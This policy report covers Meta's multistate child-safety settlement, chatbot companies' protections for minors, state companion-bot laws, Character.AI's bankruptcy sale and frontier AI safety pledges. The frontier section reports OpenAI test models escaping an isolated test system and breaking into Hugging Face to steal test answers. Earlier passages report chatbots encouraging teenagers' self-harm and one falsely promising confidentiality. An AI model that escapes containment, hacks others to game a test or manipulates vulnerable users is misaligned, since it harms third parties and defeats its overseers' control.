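Time limits for teenagers work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. The settlement requires the company to look for children under 13 and for teenagers who gave an adult's birthday, which means analyzing information about all users. Critics worry that this will erode privacy and make anonymous use harder.

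To get these checks, the states released their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs for its model for detecting under-13s, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*. Such a model has to learn from data about young children, which COPPA restricts. In return, the states got numerical standards for the model's accuracy and a limited rule on deleting data. The FTC was not a party to the settlement, so it could presumably still bring its own COPPA case.

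The exchange is defensible because, without age checks, any teenager could escape the limits by lying about a birthday, and a numerical standard gives the auditor something to measure. But the settlement leaves Meta with more information about children's ages and does little about how it uses young people's data in general. EPIC objected that more work was needed on the "abusive underlying data practices" behind the harm. The FTC's stalled proposal to ban Meta from profiting from minors' data would have gone much further in restricting data use.

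The speech objection is that a government probably could not pass a law that closes a lawful website to 16-year-olds at midnight. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reported that some observers argued the states had won terms that would not have survived constitutional review if a statute or a court had imposed them. Calvert listed a related criticism, that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation", in which a large company helps write rules that its competitors must then follow.

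A company can choose to close its own app at night and promise the states that it will. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, saw an advantage in this because the settlement speeds up a framework that lawmakers had wanted for years but could not require. The restriction is also milder because direct messages stay open and a parent can lift the limits. But Meta made its choice while facing a demand for $200 billion, and teenagers, who also have a right to read and post, did not take part in the negotiations.

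If the critics are right about the law, the settlement is also less durable than it looks. When the time limits expire, Congress might be unable to replace them with a statute. Meta could then remove the limits, and the states would need a new lawsuit or agreement to restore them.

### Florida, New Mexico and Texas

Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the main settlement. Texas settled separately on terms that include more than $1 billion, stricter age verification and its own two-hour limit, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

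Florida refused to join the settlement. Meta has said that the new protections will apply in participating states and territories, so it has no duty under this judgment to give them to teenagers in Florida. It might extend them to Florida anyway, because a separate version of Instagram for one state would be awkward to run and hard to defend in public.

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement because it had already won its case. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the national settlement did not go as far as what New Mexico had secured alone. The amounts per resident support his claim. New Mexico's judgment of nearly $1 billion is about $470 for each of its 2.1 million residents, while California's guaranteed share of $1.54 billion is about $40 for each of its roughly 39 million.

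This comparison favors states that hold out, but a state that refuses to settle must be ready to prove its own case. New Mexico risked losing at trial, and a court's award can be reduced or overturned on appeal. The states that settled get their first payment within weeks and the new protections within months.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Meta's first installment was due by September 26. The auditor was due to be chosen by about October 26, but no selection had been reported by early December. Most of the product changes are not due until about the end of February 2027.

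Google and TikTok did not immediately comment when the states announced the deal, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In November, AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) still described the full $18 billion as a potential payment, which suggests that neither company had accepted the offer. Texas had scheduled a child-safety trial against TikTok for the fall, as the journalist Louis Amestoy reported, and the outcome could change TikTok's view of the offer.

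The attorneys general don't consider the settlement sufficient. About two months after signing it, nearly all of them urged Congress to pass further protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*. A statute would cover every platform and would not expire when Meta's agreement does.

Nobody can yet say whether the settlement has durably changed Meta, because the company has not yet had to make most of the required changes. Outsiders could run a first test in March 2027 by opening a teenager's account after midnight. They can't test durability until the first five years of the time limit and night block end, when Meta may be free to remove them.

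## Chatbot companies and minors after the 2025 hearings

AI chatbot companies restricted what teenagers could do much sooner than Instagram had. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters that other users create, stopped offering minors open-ended conversations 13 months after a parent first sued it over a child's death. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Meta also added protections for teenagers. The companies made nearly all of these changes voluntarily. In October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put its service and its users' conversations up for sale.

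### What the parents told the Senate

Three parents who had each already sued a chatbot company testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 16, 2025. Their accounts are in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025).

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 after months of romantic and sexual role play on Character.AI. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him it was not human or that he should get help. Matthew Raine's son Adam, 16, started using ChatGPT for homework. Raine said that over six months ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to step in. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her son to harm himself and turned him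 against his parents. He was living in a residential treatment center.

Doe also said the company had fought her lawsuit by arguing that her son, at 15, had accepted a contract that sent disputes to private arbitration and capped the company's liability at $100. If courts routinely enforced such terms, lawsuits would put little pressure on chatbot companies. Character.AI settled several families' cases in early 2026 for undisclosed sums, so no jury weighed their claims, and the public doesn't know whether the company promised them any safety changes.

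No company sent a witness, so the hearing produced no sworn promises like those Mark Zuckerberg made in 2018. Senator Josh Hawley, who led the hearing, said he had asked Zuckerberg to come or send someone. Two days after the hearing, Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap.

The FTC had begun its own inquiry the week before, sending orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The orders demanded information. They were not consent orders and did not require any company to change a product. The FTC asked how the companies tested their chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits, made money from engagement and used what people told the chatbots. It used a power meant for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The inquiry does not appear to have led to an order against any of the seven by early December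 2026, although the agency had by then opened a wider investigation of AI risks at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

### What each company changed

| When | Company | Change | Pressure shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2025 | Character.AI | A separate version for under-18s and reports for parents | Garcia and Doe sued in fall 2024 |
| Around the start of September 2025 | Meta | Chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance with teenagers, who lost access to some characters | Leaked internal rules, a letter from attorneys general and a Texas investigation |
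| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | The Raines sued in August; the Senate hearing |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s | More lawsuits, the hearing, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | The company had announced it on the day of the hearing |
| January 2026 | Meta | Decision to suspend teenagers' access to AI characters | A trial in New Mexico was about to begin |
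| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls | Florida sued in June |

OpenAI's parental controls work only if a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory, and OpenAI may alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. Age prediction, which does not depend on parents, estimates from how someone uses ChatGPT whether they are under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. Since few families turned on Instagram's parental supervision, age prediction will probably reach many more teenagers than the parental controls will, provided its estimates are accurate.

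Character.AI made the most drastic change. It first limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then barred them from it entirely, leaving them other activities such as making videos and stories. The company described these steps as "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

Meta's suspension covered its AI characters, which have distinct personalities, and was to last until the company had built a new version for teenagers. Teenagers could still use Meta's general assistant, which had done badly in the tests senators heard about.

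### Lawsuits came first

The first changes at Character.AI and OpenAI each followed a family's lawsuit. Raine testified that OpenAI admitted flaws in its systems on the day his family sued, three weeks before the hearing. Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* noted that Meta and OpenAI had announced restrictions on discussing suicide the week before the FTC sent its orders. Those announcements came before the hearing, so it can't have caused them, though Hawley had been publicly investigating Meta since August.

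OpenAI also faced officials who had more power over it than a Senate subcommittee did. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its plan to restructure its business. *Too Much Chatter?*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that they told the company child safety was part of their review. A week after the hearing, California's attorney general said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

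The hearing probably affected when OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction, which it published hours before the parents testified. Instagram had done much the same with Take a Break. OpenAI did carry out the plan, but not until four months later.

Character.AI's ban is the strongest evidence that the hearing had a larger effect. The company announced it on October 29, one day after Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The parents' testimony had helped build support for such a bill. But Character.AI was also defending several lawsuits, including one that another family filed on the day of the hearing, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. A small company losing money had good reason to drop its riskiest users regardless of what the Senate did. Overall, the lawsuits seem to have mattered more than the hearing, because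 they threatened the companies with damages and forced them to hand over records.

### Did the protections work?

The evidence is limited. The advocacy group Common Sense Media worked with Stanford Medicine to test chatbots on accounts registered to fictional teenagers. Its witness at the hearing, Robbie Torney, said that even when testers made obvious references to suicide, Meta AI offered appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. Most of this testing took place before Meta's changes, but Torney said his researchers were still getting dangerous material about self-harm and eating disorders the night before the hearing. Meta had announced its new restrictions by then but may not have finished introducing them.

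In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, got around ChatGPT's new parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and creating another account. Age prediction should make this workaround less effective, because a new account would still show signs that its user was a teenager.

Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory published a broader test of ChatGPT, Meta AI, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude that November. They found the chatbots had improved at answering short, explicit messages about suicide but still missed warning signs in longer conversations. This is a serious weakness, since the conversations Garcia and Raine described lasted for months. Common Sense Media campaigns for chatbot laws, and its tests, like the tests of Instagram's safety tools, don't measure how often teenagers come to harm.

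Testing is also legally risky. In his written answers after the hearing, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025) complained that the platforms' terms of service created significant legal uncertainty for independent researchers. As on Instagram, outsiders can't easily tell how many teenagers have registered as adults.

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would add more. The states want penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).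 If courts order those safeguards, OpenAI could not remove them whenever it liked.

### From pledges to state laws

State legislatures have already made some of the companies' promises legal requirements. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 states with laws on companion chatbots by September 1. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were to take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for directing suicidal users to help. Ten add protections for minors.

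California's first law, in force since January 2026, was fairly mild. When a company knew a user was a minor, it had to remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. A company could avoid these duties by not learning its users' ages.

A second California law, signed on September 10 and named after Adam Raine, closes that gap. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children. From July 1, 2027, a company that allows children to use its chatbot must also:

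- assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot;
- turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations by default;
- respond to a credible, imminent threat of suicide by notifying a linked parent or giving the child a direct way to reach a crisis line;
- submit to independent audits.

New York went further in October by banning a dozen kinds of chatbot behavior with minors, including flattery, encouraging secrecy, and claiming to be a real person or to have feelings. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state's attorney general can sue over violations. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that penalties could include shutting a chatbot down and destroying its data. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that several categories were vague. For example, it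 is hard to say when ordinary politeness becomes flattery. A court may have trouble enforcing such a rule, as with the FTC's order against LabMD.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) objects to age checks for all users because they make companies collect more personal information. She proposes that parents set a marker on a child's device that apps would have to check. This would protect privacy better, but it would miss children whose parents never set one, and the parents at the hearing said they had not known what their children's chatbots were doing.

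These laws bind every company that offers a covered chatbot in the state, including one that buys an existing service. Their main weakness is political. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Congress could override the state laws.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had large legal bills, but Futurism reporter Harrison Dupré noted that it also spent more running the service than it earned. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that protecting minors ruined the company, although losing teenagers' conversations can't have helped it attract investors.

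Character.AI's most valuable assets included its AI models and its users' accounts. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the data for sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The data included private conversations, location data and scores that the company had assigned to users it considered at risk. The company had stopped offering open-ended chat to minors, but it still had records of what they had already typed.

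During its bankruptcy, Character.AI argued that its privacy policy allowed it to transfer users' data along with the business (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). California's attorney general said the company had promised not to sell users' data. A chatbot posing as a therapist had also told consumer groups testing the service, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to a court filing by the states quoted by Jones (2026) in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and 39 states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman, but on October 30 the judge declined to require one.

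The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was incorporated one day before Character.AI selected it. It offered $10 million in cash, and its proposed contract did not require it to keep any existing privacy protections. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

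In late November, attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations. Smirks and Pangs won the auction the following week with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of under-18 users or their associated data.

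The states' objection probably helped to secure this exclusion, which is a real gain for users who are still minors. But it seems to leave out three groups of records:

- Someone who used the service at 15 and has since turned 18 now has an adult's account. The states had asked for protection of any chats that users created as minors.
- Children who registered with a false age also appear to be adults.
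- The AI models are part of the sale, and the company may have trained them on minors' conversations. Withholding the accounts does not remove what a model has already learned.

The company's announcement also did not commit it to deleting the minors' data that it keeps.

Similarly, no public order requires a new owner to keep Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, which began as the company's own policy. The orders against X and TikTok, by contrast, bind successors. Character.AI said the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety standards, but if Smirks and Pangs allowed minors to use open-ended chat again, the states would have to rely on their chatbot and consumer protection laws, which regulate such conversations but mostly don't forbid them.

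In early December, the sale still needed the bankruptcy court's approval, and Judge Brendan Shannon had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. The states had asked him to exclude the sensitive data and to require the safeguards in state law as conditions of the sale. Such conditions would bind the buyer, but Character.AI's promises to its users apparently do not.

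## Frontier AI developers' safety pledges

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have made safety promises to governments since 2023. The promises cover large-scale dangers, such as models that help someone make a biological weapon or that escape their developer's control.

When the promises began, no American law required these companies to test their models for such dangers. By 2026 most leading American developers were publishing safety plans and test results, largely as promised. But four companies had weakened or dropped their most demanding promise, which was to stop work on a model that became too dangerous. California now requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI under older laws, after the company's models broke into another company's servers.

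### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted eight commitments from the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have staff and outsiders probe their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
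- protect their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned and that a thief could use to run it;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
- study risks to society, including bias and harm to children;
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

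Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies did any of this.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents made more specific commitments. Before a summit in Paris the following February, each would publish a safety framework describing which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework had to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. If safeguards could not keep the risks below that threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

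Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks. The Seoul text encouraged companies to take advice from governments and other outsiders, but each company set its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged the results.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed. Their evidence stops at December 31, 2024, so the scores are now a historical record and do not describe current practice. They worked as follows:

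1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words.
2. They collected what each company had published about its practices, partly with an AI search tool. They did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis.
3. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

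The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven original signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic had described a program for catching insiders who might steal the weights. Companies averaged 34% on offering rewards for reporting flaws. Their highest average, 92%, was for labeling AI-generated sound and images, but many received credit automatically because they made no models that produce either.

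These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company scored zero whether it had done nothing or had done the work without publishing evidence, even though only the commitment on public reports required publication. This matters most for the security of model weights, because companies have good reason to keep their defenses secret. Some of the eleven zeros in that category may therefore belong to companies with decent security, and a few belong to companies that mostly don't develop their own models.

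The method could also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct undermined it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

The study cannot show whether signing changed companies' practices. Wang and colleagues suspected that the earliest signers scored well because their existing practices fit the commitments. They recommended that future pledges state what evidence would count as fulfillment and require each company to report on its progress, perhaps after six months. Without such a report, outsiders can't tell whether a company that says little about its commitments is keeping them.

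### Late and missing safety reports

The promise to publish safety reports is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its report. Three cases from 2025 tested this promise.

| Model | Released | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | A short one on April 16 | The first release was experimental |
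| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No full report | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | Little public explanation |

OpenAI had the best excuse because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time, and OpenAI already had more capable models than GPT-4.1. It also published some of GPT-4.1's test results that May.

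Google's explanation is weaker, since the public could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the world's most capable models. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over the delay. Google said it was honoring them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also signed in Seoul. It published a draft framework on time in February 2025, promised a final one within three months and took about six.

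All three companies still publish more about safety than they had to before 2023. But a report published weeks after a release can't help anyone decide beforehand whether the release is safe, which was much of the reason for requesting such reports.

### The promise to stop

The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for safety frameworks alone was a B-, according to the institute's two-page summary. These grades can't be compared with Wang's percentages because the experts judged the quality of each company's practices, while Wang looked for evidence that a company had done specific things.

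The reviewers' most important finding concerned the promise to stop. They reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous threshold. The companies' reasons mostly concern competition:

- **OpenAI** rewrote its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.
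- **Google DeepMind** wrote in its February 2025 framework that its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that they would do much less good if only some companies used them.
- **Anthropic** dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. In place of the promise it offered regular public reports on its models' risks and more outside review.

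The institute's summary does not say which reasons Meta gave.

Anthropic's argument may be correct. A pause by one company would probably delay dangerous AI only slightly if several competitors were months behind. But competitors were close behind in 2023 too, and a promise to stop is only useful when stopping would hurt the company. If a company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, regulators should not have counted on it.

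The companies' old and new frameworks are public and show the retreat from pause pledges. This evidence doesn't depend on grades from the Future of Life Institute's panel, which may grade harshly because the institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

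### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with some of the safeguards that normally block hacking turned off. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test system, but they found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the test, KQED reported.

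OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a risk level named "Critical". A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

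In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, Nolan (2026) quoted several experts who thought the models met this definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed but acknowledged some room for dispute. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It promised a technical report, which it later published along with an independent one.

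Even after a real attack, outsiders could not establish whether the promise to halt applied. OpenAI had written the definition, would decide whether a model met it, and held most of the evidence.

A similar dispute had arisen in February, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The company treated the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk, one level below Critical. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the framework's wording was ambiguous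 and said it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently for that long.

### Promises kept at a cost

Companies have sometimes accepted the drawbacks of stricter safeguards without proof that the safeguards were needed. OpenAI applied its cybersecurity protections to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model was a High risk, though it had no definitive evidence that it was. Anthropic had done the same in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections against helping people make biological weapons. Such protections use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate researchers. That same month, though, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the model's weights against some of its own employees.

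In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The restrictions came from Anthropic's own terms of use, not from its pledges in Washington or Seoul. Still, the episode is good evidence that a company can keep a specific restriction when a large customer objects.

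OpenAI did not keep a safety pledge that would have been expensive. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI more intelligent than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that amount. The pledge was precise, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping it because only the company could see the figures.

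### What executives asked Congress for

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and revoke the license of any developer that broke safety standards. He also supported independent audits.

OpenAI later became less welcoming of regulation. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. It argued that such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

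A company can consistently support a federal license and oppose a state law. Altman's 2023 proposal is much harder to reconcile with his 2025 testimony, since a licensing agency would approve models before release. He could reasonably have changed his mind as Chinese competition grew, and he still said he favored some regulation. But senators who expected OpenAI to support binding rules after hearing him in 2023 would have been disappointed for the next three years.

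The company changed its position again after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen its AI safety law, according to the blogger Goryachev.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July 2023 that advanced models needed mandatory testing. Anthropic later sought changes that weakened California's SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025, it endorsed the state's narrower law. Anthropic's actions were closer to Amodei's testimony, although the company also preferred rules that left developers considerable freedom.

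The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

### How pledges are becoming legal duties

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after eight members of Congress from California wrote to him calling the dangers the bill addressed "hypothetical" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules. OpenAI must also follow terms it accepted from two attorneys general in 2025.

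| Rule | What triggers liability | Maximum penalty | Known enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not publishing a framework or required reports, not following the framework, making materially false statements about compliance, or not reporting a critical incident | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar failures, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None; takes effect in January 2027 |
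| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Breaking the Act's duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine reported; power to fine began in August 2026 |
| Terms for OpenAI's restructuring | Breaking the agreement with California or Delaware's conditions | No fixed fine announced | No case over the terms |

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must send the office quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation.

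*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that AI changes too fast for legislators to specify the right precautions, so the law leaves their design to companies and gives the state ways to verify what companies report. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point.

The weakness of SB 53 is that a developer can lower its own standards as long as it publishes the revised framework and explains the change. Johnston described the law as requiring little more than choosing a voluntary plan and being honest about it. Because breaking a promise is risky under the law but withdrawing one is fairly easy, companies have a reason to write vaguer promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have already complained that frameworks often lack numerical thresholds. Vague wording could defeat enforcement,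 as it did in the LabMD case.

The law also did not require a report on the most serious incident of its first year, the Hugging Face attack. California officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho found. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage (Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025)). A break-in that hurts nobody can fall outside all of the categories. Winshell (2025) had reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying.

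In Europe, the code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. The Act's potential fines are also far larger than California's, since 3% of revenue would be billions of dollars for Google or Meta.

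### OpenAI's restructuring and California's lawsuit

Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its restructuring. Their review ended in October 2025 with binding safety terms. The nonprofit kept control of the business, and its safety and security committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. Directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety decisions.

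Few other pledges in this field give a named group the authority to stop a release. But the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, before there was a release to stop. The committee is also part of OpenAI, so its independence depends on who sits on it and what they learn. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that in May 2026 a coalition of critics asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to reconsider whether the new structure provided enough oversight of executives.

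After the attack, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, and California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on November 16.

The lawsuit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight, but broke its own policies and missed signs that its models had escaped. It also alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI reportedly told the state that it had lost control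 of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though that number doesn't show how serious the other incidents were.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). As in the New Mexico case against Meta, the total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

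OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such behavior. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to provide details about the full set of incidents.

No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins or OpenAI settles, a court could order specific protections for testing dangerous models. OpenAI could not revise those protections on its own, the way it can revise its framework. The case could also show that a developer's public assurances about safety are enforceable even where SB 53 does not apply.

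### Federal plans for 2027

Congress could still replace these state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed a similar provision in the annual defense bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Republican leaders then dropped the provision. In December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

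In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to Roll Call (2026), Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Their revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override fewer state laws and require independent assessments of developers that spend heavily on AI research. Supporters quoted by Obernolte's office prefer one national standard to fifty different ones. A federal law with strong audits could impose stricter duties on developers than California's SB 53 does, but one that blocked state laws and had weak audits would leave them with fewer duties than they have now.

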